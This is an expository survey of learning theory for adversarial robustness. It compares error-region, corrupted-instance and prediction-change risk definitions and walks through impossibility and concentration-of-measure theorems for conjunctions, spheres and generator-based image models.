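Leslie Valiant introduced the standard theory of learning from examples, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in 1984. For every distribution D, a PAC learner must with high probability return a classifier with low ordinary error, using a number of examples that grows only polynomially with n and with the accuracy required. Many classes of functions, including conjunctions and parities, can be learned this way.

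Gourdeau and colleagues proved that, once error-region risk replaces ordinary error, only trivial classes remain learnable for every D against an attacker who can flip a single bit. A trivial class contains at most two functions, and if it contains two, they disagree on every input, so one labelled example identifies the true one.

The proof generalises the two-dictator example. Any other class contains two functions that agree on some string z but disagree on a string one bit flip away. The proof uses a distribution whose strings almost always match z in every bit relevant to the two functions. A sample of polynomial size then has a fair chance of containing no string that distinguishes them, yet the attacker can expose the difference by flipping one bit of nearly every input.

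Gourdeau contrasts the impossibility result with a 2019 theorem by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, which gives guarantees for every distribution under the corrupted-instance definition. Their learner enlarges its training set by copying the label of x to every point in the ball around x. This is legitimate under the corrupted-instance definition because the copied label is correct by definition. Under the error-region definition, the learner would be inventing values of c.

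Learning under the error-region definition becomes possible again with assumptions about D. One such assumption is that D is log-Lipschitz, meaning that flipping a single bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor. The uniform distribution meets this condition, but the dictator distribution does not, because a single flip can turn a string with positive probability into one with zero probability. For log-Lipschitz distributions, Gourdeau and colleagues proved that monotone conjunctions are learnable if the attacker's budget is at most about log n. If the budget grows faster than log n, no algorithm can learn them from polynomially many examples, even under the uniform distribution.

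The algorithm behind the positive result is the same one as in FIND-S, and the argument treats short and long targets separately:

- If c has a short list, examples with label 1 are common enough for the algorithm to find c exactly.
- If c has a long list, a typical string has too many zeros among c's variables for log n flips to repair. The learned rule errs only where c outputs 1, and the attacker almost never gets there.

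For the 20-variable target from the experiment, about 6% of strings are within six flips (roughly the base-2 logarithm of 100) of an error, and 59% are within ten.

The proof of the negative result uses an attacker who can flip ρ bits and two conjunctions of 2ρ variables each, with no variables in common. Both conjunctions output 0 on nearly every random string, so a modest sample probably has only 0 labels and fits both. But in a random string, there is at least a 50% chance that at least half of one conjunction's variables are already 1. The attacker can set the rest to 1 with at most ρ flips, and the two conjunctions almost certainly disagree on the resulting string.

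Gourdeau turned this into a bound on the amount of data. When the budget ρ is at least 6, a learner needs more than 2^(1.7ρ) examples, which is about 131,000 at a budget of 10 and 17 billion at a budget of 20. Each extra bit of budget more than triples the number needed. With the experiment's 7,232 examples, no algorithm could have guaranteed a low risk at a budget of 10, so the poor error-region figure was not due to the choice of FIND-S.

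### Asking about nearby inputs

A learner can try to get the missing labels through membership queries, in which it picks an input and receives the true label. If it may pick any input, it can identify a monotone conjunction c exactly with n queries. The string of all ones always has label 1, so setting one bit at a time to 0 shows which variables c requires.

In practice, someone has to answer the learner's membership queries. When Baum and Lang tried such queries on handwritten characters in 1992, the algorithm often generated images that the human labellers could not recognize. The later local membership query model limits queries to inputs within a fixed distance of a training example, which are more likely to make sense to a labeller.

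*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) shows that local membership queries do not help enough with conjunctions. The result allows negated variables and keeps the uniform distribution. At a budget of ρ, an algorithm with 2^ρ random examples and 2^(ρ−1) local membership queries still cannot guarantee a low error-region risk, even if it can query points at any distance from the examples. A list of 2ρ variables gives 2^(2ρ) possible conjunctions, depending on which variables are negated, and an answer of 0 rules out only one of them. The argument does not cover monotone conjunctions, because without negations each list gives only one function.

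Their alternative is the local equivalence query. The learner submits its current classifier h and a training example x. It receives either confirmation that h and c agree throughout a ball around x or a counterexample, an input z in the ball with h(z) ≠ c(z). If the ball's radius equals the attacker's budget, the reply gives the error-region loss at x, which the learner could not compute itself.

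Queries with a smaller radius than the attacker's are not enough for the learner. Suppose D always produces the string of all zeros, and c is either the conjunction of the first ρ variables or that of the first ρ + 1. Both conjunctions output 0 on every string with fewer than ρ ones, so queries with a radius below ρ cannot distinguish them. An attacker with ρ flips can set exactly the first ρ bits to 1, and on that string the shorter conjunction outputs 1 and the longer one outputs 0.

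With the full radius, Gourdeau and colleagues showed that conjunctions are learnable for every distribution. For the monotone case, the method is FIND-S with queries added. The learner starts with all the variables and asks about each training example in turn. Every variable that c requires is still on h's list, so a counterexample can only be a string on which c outputs 1 and h outputs 0. Each counterexample removes at least one variable, so there are at most n of them. With 100 variables, 7,232 examples and at most 7,332 queries bring the error-region risk down to 1% with 95% probability. In the original experiment, the same 7,232 examples guaranteed only a low ordinary error. The queries supply the strings with label 1 that random sampling almost never produced.

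### Why labels cannot replace equivalence queries

In ordinary PAC learning, a learner does not need equivalence queries because it can check whether h is close enough to c by drawing random examples and counting h's mistakes. If h errs often, a mistake soon turns up, so if the learner finds none, the error is probably small.

This shortcut fails for a ball, because a single bad point anywhere in it counts as a full loss. Gourdeau shows this with singletons, functions that output 1 on exactly one string. Suppose D always produces the same x, and the special string lies within the budget of x. A learner that queries labels can test only one string at a time. With 100 bits and a budget of 10, a billion label queries would cover less than 0.01% of the ball. One local equivalence query, with the constant 0 as h, returns the special string.

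Labels are sometimes enough. If c is a parity function, the learner can take one labelled example, flip each of its n bits in turn and ask for the new label. Parities are easy because flipping any one bit that c uses always changes the label, so the learner can identify c with n questions.

Equivalence queries are also limited, because a learner may keep receiving counterexamples forever. For example, the true rule might output 1 for numbers from 0 to 1 that are above some threshold. Whatever threshold the learner proposes, there may be a counterexample between it and the true one. Gourdeau and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the attacker's precision, so that a counterexample counts only if h and c disagree on everything within a small distance τ of it. With τ = 1/1024, the best learner receives at most nine counterexamples.

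The larger difficulty is that nobody can answer the query. A person can label one image but cannot confirm that a classifier is right about every image in a ball. The closest practical substitute is to run an attack that searches for inputs on which h errs and to train on what it finds, which Gourdeau and colleagues describe as an imperfect implementation of their query. The attack can supply counterexamples, but failing to find one does not confirm that h agrees with c throughout the ball. Common attacks also look for h(z) ≠ c(x), since c(z) is unavailable, so some of the "counterexamples" may be inputs that h labels correctly. Training h to change its answer on those inputs would make it less accurate.

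### The case for each definition

The prediction-change definition, which needs no true labels, suits someone who wants to know how easily a classifier's output changes. The figure of 50 for the FIND-S rule is a correct measure of this. The rule's output is very hard to change, but that is not evidence that the rule is right.

The best argument for the corrupted-instance definition is that ordinary labelled data are enough to measure the risk and to train against it, with guarantees for every distribution. The definition fits tasks like reading the smudged address, and tasks with a wide gap between the classes, where truth proximity holds. Gourdeau suggests that CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, mostly has such a gap, since a boat does not look much like a dog.

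Gourdeau and colleagues recommend the error-region definition when many inputs lie close to the true boundary, as in MNIST, where a few strokes turn a 3 into an 8 and some digits could be either a 1 or a 7. The definition also matters when the attacker benefits from changing the true label. Suppose the 20-variable conjunction from the experiment describes malicious files, and the FIND-S rule is the filter. An attacker can add about ten features to a harmless file and get a malicious one that the filter passes. The prediction-change definition does not count this as an attack, because the filter's answer stayed the same. The corrupted-instance definition doesn't either, because "harmless" was the right label for the original file.

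Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because they think an attacker's power should come from making h and c differ. They also take their own negative results as a sign that requiring a classifier to be correct throughout a ball may be too strict. Gourdeau mentions an alternative that Chowdhury and Urner proposed in 2022, which lets the robustness requirement vary from place to place so that a classifier may change its answer where the true label changes.

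## Concentration theorems under the error-region definition

Under the error-region definition, an input x has an adversarial example exactly when a point of the error region lies within the budget. The inputs within distance b of a set form the set's expansion by b, so

error-region risk at budget b = Pr [ x lies in the expansion of the error region by b ].

The risk therefore depends on how fast the error region grows as we add the points around it. In many high-dimensional spaces, whenever a set holds 1% of the probability, nearly every input is much closer to that set than two inputs typically are to each other. Several theorems that say adversarial examples are inevitable depend on this fact.

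### Concentration of measure

If you toss a fair coin 10,000 times, the number of heads has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of √10,000 / 2 = 50. The number could be anything from 0 to 10,000, but 99.7% of the time it lies between 4,850 and 5,150.

Each result can be written as a string of bits, with 1 for heads. About half of all strings have at most 5,000 ones. One flip changes the count by one, so the expansion of this set by 150 flips contains every string with at most 5,150 ones, which is 99.9% of all strings. Almost any string can therefore be brought into the set by changing at most 1.5% of its bits.

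The same holds for every other set of that size. Diochnos and colleagues use a 1960s theorem by Harper and Nigmatullin, which shows that among all sets of strings with a given probability, Hamming balls expand the least. The strings with at most 5,000 ones are the Hamming ball of radius 5,000 around the string of all zeros. Mathematicians call such a result an isoperimetric inequality.

The concentration function α(b) measures the effect for any space. It is the largest probability that can remain uncovered after we take a set holding at least half the probability and expand it by b:

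α(b) = 1 − inf { Pr [S expanded by b] : Pr [S] ≥ 1/2 }.

For 10,000 fair bits, α(50) is about 16%, α(100) about 2.3% and α(150) about 0.1%. A space is concentrated if α(b) is close to zero at distances much shorter than the typical distance between two random points, which is 5,000 flips for these bit strings. The interval from 0 to 1 with the uniform distribution is not concentrated. Expanding its lower half by b covers 1/2 + b of the interval, so α(b) falls to 1% only when b reaches 0.49.

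A normal Lévy family is a sequence of spaces, one for each dimension n, in which

α(b) ≤ k₁ · e^(−k₂b²/n)

with the same constants k₁ and k₂ throughout. This form assumes that typical distances are about n, as they are for bit strings up to a constant factor. The bound then becomes small once b is a few times √n. If we rescale typical distances to about 1, the same thing happens at a few times 1/√n. Paul Lévy first noticed the property on spheres. Mahloujifar and colleagues also list the normal distribution in n dimensions, the solid cube and ball, random permutations, and any list of n independent entries under the Hamming distance.

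### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues (AAAI 2019) applies to any concentrated space. Let ε be the ordinary error of h.

- If ε > α(b₁), the error-region risk at budget b₁ is more than 1/2.
- If in addition γ ≥ α(b₂), the risk at budget b₁ + b₂ is at least 1 − γ.

The proof of the first part is by contradiction. Let E be the error region, which has probability ε, and suppose its expansion by b₁ has probability at most 1/2. Then the set S of all inputs outside that expansion has probability at least 1/2. By the definition of α, expanding S by b₁ gives a set with probability at least 1 − α(b₁), which is more than 1 − ε. The probabilities of this set and E add up to more than 1, so the two sets must share a point x. Since x is in the expansion of S, it lies within b₁ of some y in S. But x is also an error, so y belongs to the expansion of E, which contradicts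 the definition of S.

For the second part, the expansion of E by b₁ holds more than half the probability, so the definition of α applies to it. Expanding it by a further b₂ leaves out a probability of at most α(b₂) ≤ γ. Every input in the resulting set is within b₂ of an input that is within b₁ of an error, so an attacker with a budget of b₁ + b₂ can reach an error from it.

The proof depends on the error region only through its probability. It does not use the training method, the number of labels or the region's shape, and Mahloujifar and colleagues note that any other undesirable event could replace error. The true labelling function c matters only because it determines which inputs are errors, and so determines ε.

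### Numbers for strings of bits

Diochnos and colleagues had already used the isoperimetric inequality to get sharper figures for uniformly random bits. With 10,000 bits, flipping about 117 raises a 1% error to 50%, and flipping about 234 raises it to 99%.

We can check these figures by counting ones. The hardest error region to reach is a Hamming ball, such as the set of strings with at most 4,883 ones, which contains about 1% of all strings. A typical string has 5,000 ones, so it is 117 flips away. About 99% of strings have at most 5,117 ones, so 234 flips are enough for them.

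The general formula uses the bell curve. Write z(p) for the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability p, so that z(1%) is about 2.33. To raise an error of ε to one half, an attacker needs about

z(ε) · √n / 2

flips when n is large. Reaching 99% takes another z(1%) · √n / 2. Direct calculation gives nearly the same multiples of √n at 1,000 and 100,000 bits. Diochnos and colleagues also proved slightly weaker bounds for every n, which come to 152 and 304 flips at 10,000 bits.

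The AAAI theorem gives looser figures here because it covers more cases. For any 10,000 independent entries, fair or not, it gives about 230 changes to reach 50% and 460 to reach 99%.

These figures are upper limits on what an attacker needs, and most error regions are much easier to reach. If h is wrong on a random 1% of strings, about 100 of each string's 10,000 neighbours are errors, so a single flip is enough from almost any string. The Hamming ball is the best case for the defender because it packs all the errors together.

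### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on trained networks. Their task has an exact true labelling function. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and its label is the sphere it lies on.

A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million more. An attack then moved each test point along its own sphere, so the true label could not change. The attack found errors near typical points, at an average distance of 0.18 on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

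Gilmer and colleagues proved a bound for the inner sphere. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of it, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

z(μ) / √n.

At 500 dimensions this is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, and only 0.23 for one in ten million. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, as it does for bit strings, but here the sets that expand the least are caps, the parts of a sphere on one side of a flat cut. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator, so even a cap holding 1% of the surface has its edge close to the equator.

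They then compared the bound with 60 trained models, covering three network designs and five training set sizes. Wherever the error rate was large enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the bound, so the networks were about as robust as their error rates allowed. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters followed the same curve as a much simpler one. On this task, then, moving errors further from typical points requires lowering the error rate.

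### What the argument assumes

The argument from concentration to adversarial examples has three premises:

- The inputs come from a concentrated space.
- The ordinary error is larger than α(b₁).
- The total budget, b₁ + b₂, counts as a small change.

Concentration depends on both the distribution D and the distance, and high dimension does not guarantee it. The two spheres, taken as one space, are not concentrated at short distances. The inner sphere holds half the probability, and expanding it by less than 0.3 reaches no point of the outer one, so α(b) stays at 1/2. At such budgets, the AAAI theorem applied to the whole task has no consequence for any classifier with an error below 50%. The bound of Gilmer and colleagues avoids this problem by treating the inner sphere separately and requiring errors on that sphere. If a network errs only on the inner sphere, an attacker who starts on the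 outer sphere with a budget below 0.3 and must end on one of the spheres can't reach an error. A wide gap between classes therefore limits the argument to one class at a time. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open the empirical question of whether photographs are concentrated.

Whether an attacker has the budget the theorem requires depends on whether that budget is a share of the input or a fixed number of bit flips. The required share shrinks as the dimension grows. Going from 1% to 99% error takes flipping about 23% of the bits at n = 100, 2.3% at n = 10,000 and 0.23% at n = 1,000,000. But the number of flips rises from 23 to more than 2,000 over that range, so an attacker limited to a fixed number eventually falls short.

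Flipping a small share of the bits can also change the true label. Suppose c outputs 1 on strings with more than 5,000 ones. Then 117 flips are enough to change the true label of about 98% of strings. The correct answer for an x′ that the theorem guarantees may therefore have changed while h's answer has not. In the panda example, only the classifier's answer changed.

The error premise is the one that makes the conclusion conditional.

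### Classifiers with no errors

A perfect classifier has an empty error region, whose expansion is empty at any distance, so it has no adversarial examples even if the attacker can change every bit. The theorem is consistent with this, because it proves vulnerability only when the error ε is greater than α(b₁), and here ε = 0. It does not show that every classifier has errors.

The spheres provide an actual example. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a quadratic network, whose only hidden layer squares its values. The boundary between its two answers is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients, one for each axis. The network classifies every point correctly exactly when all the coefficients lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1, because the ellipsoid then fits between the spheres. After the network was trained on 50 million points, all 500 coefficients were in this range, so it had no adversarial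 examples on the spheres.

As the ten-input example showed, zero ordinary error does not always mean an empty error region. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody remark in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (2019) that a classifier with zero ordinary error also has zero error-region risk. This is true for uniformly random bits, because every string has positive probability and so any mistake adds to the ordinary error. It can fail in a continuous space. Suppose a classifier on the 500-dimensional inner sphere is wrong only on one equator. Its ordinary error is zero, because a random point has zero probability of landing there, but its error-region risk at distance 0.1 is about 97%, because that much of the sphere lies within 0.1 of the equator.

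### Do learned classifiers always keep some error?

Defenders of the inevitability claim can reply that h = c is mathematically possible but training hardly ever achieves it. Results on the spheres give this reply some support. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same quadratic network on one million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the allowed range. They estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰, yet it still had adversarial examples. In another run, they started the network with all coefficients correct and continued ordinary training. The average test loss kept falling, but the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples. The training objective rewards confident answers on average and does not require the network to be correct everywhere.

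Diochnos and colleagues turned the reply into a theorem about the number of training examples. For example, the truth on 10,000 random bits might be either a conjunction of 26 variables or the same conjunction with one more variable. The two disagree on one string in 134 million. A sample of a million strings has less than a 1% chance of including one on which they disagree, so the learner almost certainly cannot tell which is the truth. As with the two dictators, any h it returns must have a minimum ordinary error against at least one of them, here about one in 268 million.

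That is a tiny error, but concentration magnifies it. By the formula for bit strings, about 290 flips raise it to 50% and about 405 raise it to 99%. (For these conjunctions the actual danger is greater. If the learner picks the shorter conjunction and the longer one is the truth, an average of 13.5 flips reaches an error.)

The general result covers any normal Lévy family and any class of functions that contains suitable pairs with very small disagreements. If the attacker's budget is a fraction ρ of n, a robust learner needs at least 2^(Ω(ρ²n)) examples, where Ω hides a constant factor. For any fixed ρ, this is exponential in n, even if the class is easy to learn without an attacker. Half-spaces, which divide the inputs by a flat cut, are an example when the inputs are normally distributed. In that case, the result holds for at least half of all possible true half-spaces through the centre,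 not just a few contrived ones.

An attacker can keep the error from disappearing by deleting training data. Suppose the attacker removes every training example on which the two candidate truths disagree. These examples can be a very small share of the data, and all the remaining labels are correct, but the learner can no longer tell which candidate is true, however much data it gets. Diochnos and colleagues show that an attacker who can delete data this way and then alter test inputs by √n, up to logarithmic factors, can make robust learning impossible.

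These results support "usually" rather than "always", because a learner's error can reach exactly zero. Diochnos and colleagues point out that computers store numbers with finite precision, so the set of possible truths is finite and the error eventually reaches zero, perhaps after exponentially many examples. FIND-S on short conjunctions, Gaussian elimination on parities, and the quadratic network on the spheres all get there much sooner. In each case, the learner's form closely matches the truth. Nobody knows of such a form for recognising animals in photographs.

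The bound on examples is also weak for small budgets. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) restates it as 2^(Ω(ρ²/n)) for an attacker who can flip ρ of n bits. With n = 10,000 and ρ = 10, ρ²/n is only 0.01, so the bound requires almost no examples. Gourdeau's argument about conjunctions, which does not use concentration, requires about 131,000 examples at that budget.

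### How small the error must be

For uniformly random bits, we can calculate exactly when the concentration bound stops guaranteeing a risk of one half. The table gives the approximate threshold at 10,000 bits. If the error region is any smaller, it could be a Hamming ball that fewer than half of all strings can reach within the budget.

| Budget in flips | Share of the bits | Ordinary error needed to guarantee 50% risk |
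|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.13% | 40% |
| 100 | 1% | 2.3% |
| 200 | 2% | 0.003% |
| 300 | 3% | 10⁻⁹ |
| 500 | 5% | 10⁻²³ |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10⁻⁸⁹ |
| 5,000 | 50% | a single string |

If changing 5% of the bits counts as small, the theorem applies even when errors are far too rare for any test to detect. If only 1% counts as small, a classifier with an error of 1% is below the threshold. The thresholds fall quickly with dimension. With a million bits and a budget of 1% of them, an error of about 10⁻⁸⁹ is enough. Mahloujifar and colleagues state more generally that, for normal Lévy families, a budget that is a vanishing share of the typical distance is enough unless the error is exponentially small in n.

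The gap between the spheres, 0.3, is a natural scale for judging the bound on the average distance to an error. The bound exceeds this gap once the error rate drops below about 10⁻¹¹. For the quadratic network trained on a million points, which has an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, the bound guarantees only that the average distance is at most about 0.41.

A test that finds no errors cannot establish the error premise. The theorem requires a minimum error rate, and seeing no errors in 20 million samples shows only that the rate is probably below about one in seven million. It could be 10⁻⁸, 10⁻²⁰ or zero, which have very different consequences. An attack that finds an error rules out zero but does not measure the rate. This difficulty doesn't arise for image classifiers that get one photograph in a hundred wrong, because their error rate is large enough to measure. For them, the doubtful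 premises are concentration and the size of the budget.

At 10,000 bits, a budget of log₂ n is about 13 flips. If the errors form a Hamming ball, that budget raises a 1% error only to about 2%. A scattered error region would grow much faster, so a learner at this budget needs errors that are rare and arranged so that few other inputs lie within 13 flips of them. Gourdeau shows that for several classes of simple functions, the error region has a logical structure that limits how much it expands under log n flips. The learner can then achieve low error-region risk by reducing the ordinary error to a small enough polynomial in 1/n, without finding c exactly.

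## Concentration theorems under the other two definitions

The proof of the AAAI theorem works for any large enough set of inputs, not just the error region. Under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, the set to expand is the region where h gives a different answer, which can be large even if h never makes a mistake.

### Prediction change in concentrated spaces

Mahloujifar and colleagues make this substitution in an appendix. Suppose h assigns each label to at most a fraction 1 − δ of the inputs, where δ ≤ 1/2. If α(b₁) < δ/2 and α(b₂) ≤ γ/2, then the prediction-change risk at budget b₁ + b₂ is at least 1 − γ.

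To prove this, divide the labels into two groups so that h outputs a label from the smaller group with probability between δ/2 and 1/2. For each group, take the set of inputs to which h assigns its labels, and expand that set by b₁ + b₂. Each expanded set omits at most γ/2 of the probability, so at least 1 − γ of the probability lies in both. An input in both sets has one neighbour with a label from the first group and another with a label from the second. The input's own label can match at most one of those labels, so h's prediction changes at one or both neighbours.

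Suppose the input is a string of 10,000 fair bits and a classifier h gives each of two answers on at least 1% of strings. Then about 260 flips are enough to change the answer on 99% of strings. An attacker who wants one particular answer, which h gives on 1% of strings, needs at most about 234 flips, the same as for reaching a 1% error region.

This argument doesn't use the true labelling function c. It requires only that h not be constant or nearly constant, which excludes the FIND-S rule that outputs 1 on a single string. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) also uses no true labels. Its proof is for networks with random weights and uses an isoperimetric inequality for the rotations of d-dimensional space.

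### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, also use prediction change, but with a model of where images come from. A generator g receives a list z of d independent, normally distributed numbers, called the latent vector, and turns it into an image x = g(z). Their main measure of robustness is the distance to the nearest image that the generator can produce and that h labels differently:

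r(x) = min ‖g(z′) − x‖ over all z′ with h(g(z′)) ≠ h(x).

The generator has to be smooth. In the simplest version, moving the latent vector by some distance moves the image by at most L times that distance. If h gives no label to more than half of the generated images, then

Pr [ r(x) ≤ η ] ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/2L²).

At η = 2L this is 83%. Fawzi and colleagues compare 2L with the length of a typical image, which is at least √(d − 1) after rescaling. If L is 1, the alteration is about 20% of that length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000.

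The proof uses the isoperimetric inequality for the normal distribution. Write Φ(a) for the probability that a standard normal number is below a. If a set of latent vectors has probability Φ(a), its expansion by t has probability at least Φ(a + t). For each label i, the proof applies this to the latent vectors on which h gives any other label, and then subtracts that set itself. What remains are the inputs with label i that lie within t of a change. Adding up over the labels gives

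Pr [ r(x) ≤ η ] ≥ Σ [ Φ(aᵢ + t) − Φ(aᵢ) ], with t = η/L,

where Φ(aᵢ) is the probability that h gives a label other than i.

This version is sharper and covers unbalanced classifiers. With two equally common labels and t = 2, it gives 95%. For a classifier that assigns the same label 99% of the time, it gives 37% at t = 2 and 95% at t = 4. For a constant classifier, every term is zero.

Fawzi and colleagues point out that measuring r(x) requires no true labels, so it works on unlabelled generated images. But the generator can also produce the altered image, which may be a normal picture of something else. If g draws handwritten digits, a small change in z can turn a 3 into an 8, and a classifier that reads both correctly will change its prediction.

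Another theorem by Fawzi and colleagues covers two classifiers that disagree on at most a share δ of the images, where the first gives each label to at most 1/2 − δ of them. The probability that a single alteration of size η changes both answers is then at least the first bound minus 2δ. They offer this as an explanation for why an alteration that fools one network often fools another. The theorem puts no other restriction on the two classifiers, so one of them can be c. If h has an error of 1%, at least 81% of images then have an alteration of size 2L that changes both h's answer and the true label, and the theorem doesn't require h to be wrong about the altered image.

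### A theorem about classes on a sphere

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, use the corrupted-instance definition. They draw x from the distribution of one class k, and x has an adversarial example if some x′ within distance ε has h(x′) ≠ k. The classes may overlap, so a function c need not exist.

In the simplest case, the inputs are points on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and distance is measured along the surface. There are two conditions:

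- h gives label k on at most half of the sphere. With several labels, at most one can fail this condition.
- The density of class k is nowhere more than V times the uniform density.

The theorem states that a random x from class k is misclassified or has an adversarial example with probability at least

1 − V · √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2).

The proof has three steps:

1. Let R be the region where h answers k. The rest of the sphere covers at least half of the surface. By Lévy's isoperimetric inequality, its expansion by ε is at least as large as the expansion of a half sphere, which leaves out at most a share s = √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the surface.
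2. Call a point safe if h answers k everywhere within ε of it. The safe points are exactly those outside the expansion, so they cover at most a share s of the surface.
3. Class k has a density of at most V times uniform, so a random input from the class is safe with probability at most V · s.

The proof does not assume that h makes a mistake, and the correct answers affect the bound only through V. If class k is concentrated in a small enough part of the sphere, all of it could fit among the safe points. For n = 1,001, the bound guarantees nothing once V exceeds about 237 at ε = 0.1, or about 770 million at ε = 0.2.

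### The truth on two half spheres

The theorem holds for every classifier, so it also applies to the true labelling c. Let the true classes be the northern and southern halves of the sphere in 1,001 dimensions, with inputs spread evenly over each. Each class then has a peak density twice that of the uniform distribution on the whole sphere, so V = 2. The classifier h = c assigns each label to exactly half of the sphere.

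At distance 0.1 the bound is 1 − 2 × 0.627 × e⁻⁵, or about 99.2%. The perfect classifier misclassifies nothing, so at least that share of points must have a neighbour with the other true label. (For half spheres we can calculate the share directly, and it is 99.8%.)

Nearly all of this sphere's surface is within 0.1 of the equator, as on the concentric spheres, compared with only 10% of the surface of a globe. This is a short distance, since two random points on this sphere are typically about 1.57 apart.

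The perfect classifier therefore has a corrupted-instance risk of 99.8%, and its prediction-change risk is the same. Its error-region risk is zero at every budget. A classifier that always answers "north" has a corrupted-instance risk of 50%, so by that measure it again looks better than the perfect classifier.

Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar theorem for images whose n pixel values lie between 0 and 1. If the density of class k is at most U times uniform, then for the Euclidean norm the probability is at least

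1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε).

The number of pixels does not appear in this bound, although the cube's diagonal grows as √n. Suppose every pixel value is random and the true label is whether the image is brighter than mid-grey on average. Then U = 2, and an alteration of Euclidean length 1 can change the true label of at least 99.9% of images. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, spreading that alteration evenly changes each value by about two-thirds of an 8-bit brightness step. A classifier that measures average brightness perfectly will correctly change its answer when the true label changes.

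For attackers who can change only a few pixels but can change them completely, the bound is 1 − 2U · e^(−m²/n), where m is the number of pixels changed and n is the total number of pixels. With U = 2 and n = 784, changing 69 pixels is enough for 99% of images.

The result is much weaker for the maximum norm, and Shafahi and colleagues show that a better proof would not remove this weakness. For example, if the true label depends only on whether the first pixel is brighter than 1/2, an attacker with a budget of 0.03 per pixel can change the true label of only 6% of random images.

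### A theorem that requires some error

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, also uses the corrupted-instance definition and works with one class at a time. The condition on the data, called Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality, concerns the cost of rearranging the inputs of class k into some other distribution Q. The root-mean-square distance moved must be at most

σ · √(2 × the relative entropy of Q),

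where relative entropy measures how much Q differs from the class's own distribution, and σ acts as the noise level of the class. Normal distributions satisfy this condition, as do uniform distributions on spheres. So do smooth transformations of such distributions, which means the condition covers the generators of Fawzi and colleagues.

Now let err be the share of class k that h mislabels, and let Q be the class's distribution restricted to those mislabelled inputs. The relative entropy of Q is ln(1/err). It is therefore possible to move the whole class onto inputs that h mislabels, over a root-mean-square distance of at most

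ε* = σ · √(2 ln(1/err)).

Beyond this distance, robustness falls quickly. For any budget ε ≥ ε*, h outputs k throughout the ball of radius ε for at most a fraction e^(−(ε − ε*)²/2σ²) of the inputs in the class. If σ = 1, ε* is about 3.0 for an error rate of 1% and 6.8 for an error rate of one in ten billion. In 10,000 dimensions, a normally distributed input has a length of about 100, so both distances are small by comparison. But for a perfect classifier, ε* is infinite and the theorem gives no bound.

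Dohmatob uses the same definition as Shafahi and colleagues, but they measure the region where h gives an answer other than k by its share of the whole space, while Dohmatob measures it by its probability within class k. On the half spheres with h = c, the south is half of the space, but the northern class never produces a southern point, so Dohmatob's theorem does not apply to the true labeling. When the theorem does apply and the classes don't overlap, the inputs it moves the class onto have the true label k, and h gets them wrong. Its content is therefore the same as that of the error-region theorems, even though it uses a different definition.

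If the classes overlap, even the best classifier makes some errors. Dohmatob takes an example from Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in which the label is +1 or −1 and one feature agrees with it 70% of the time. Suppose there are 10,000 other features, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the label. The sign of their average matches the label 99.87% of the time. If an attacker shifts each of these features by 0.06 towards the other label, the accuracy falls to 0.13%.

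On those 10,000 features, the altered input looks exactly like an ordinary member of the other class. Only the first feature might still point to the original label, and it is unreliable. Tsipras and colleagues proved that on this task every classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an accuracy of at most 7δ/3 under the attack. Yet anyone who saw the altered input without knowing its history would be right to choose the other class, even though that answer is counted as an error.

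### A limit for every classifier

In the lecture slides *Limits on Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Dohmatob (2019) acknowledges that "the theory fails for perfect classifiers" and presents a bound by Bhagoji and colleagues that requires no assumptions about the classifier. Suppose two classes are equally common, and a share q of each can be paired with inputs of the other so that an attacker can move both members of a pair to the same point. Any answer at that point is wrong for one of the two originals, so every classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of at least q/2.

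On the half spheres, we can pair each northern point with its mirror image in the south. At budget 0.1, the attacker can move both points of 99.8% of these pairs to the same place on the equator. Any classifier then gives both points the same label and gets one of them wrong, so its corrupted-instance risk is at least 49.9%, and always answering "north" is almost optimal.

In a task like reading the smudged address, the original label cannot be recovered because the altered input no longer contains enough information. The same calculation gives no reason to expect a mistake if the task is to label the altered input itself.

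### What each theorem requires

The table includes the AAAI theorem for comparison.

| Theorem | Definition | Main conditions | Perfect classifier | Constant classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahloujifar and colleagues, main theorem | Error-region | Concentrated inputs; ordinary error above α(b₁) | No adversarial examples | Vulnerable if it errs often enough |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues, appendix | Prediction-change | Concentrated inputs; no label too common | Vulnerable if the true labels are not too unbalanced | Risk is zero |
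| Fawzi and colleagues | Prediction-change | Smooth generator with normally distributed input | Vulnerable if the true labels are not too unbalanced | Risk is zero |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Corrupted-instance | Label k on at most half the space; density of class k not too peaked | Vulnerable | No bound for the class it always names; wrong on all others |
| Dohmatob | Corrupted-instance | Transportation-cost inequality; some error on class k | No bound | No bound for the class it always names; wrong on all others |

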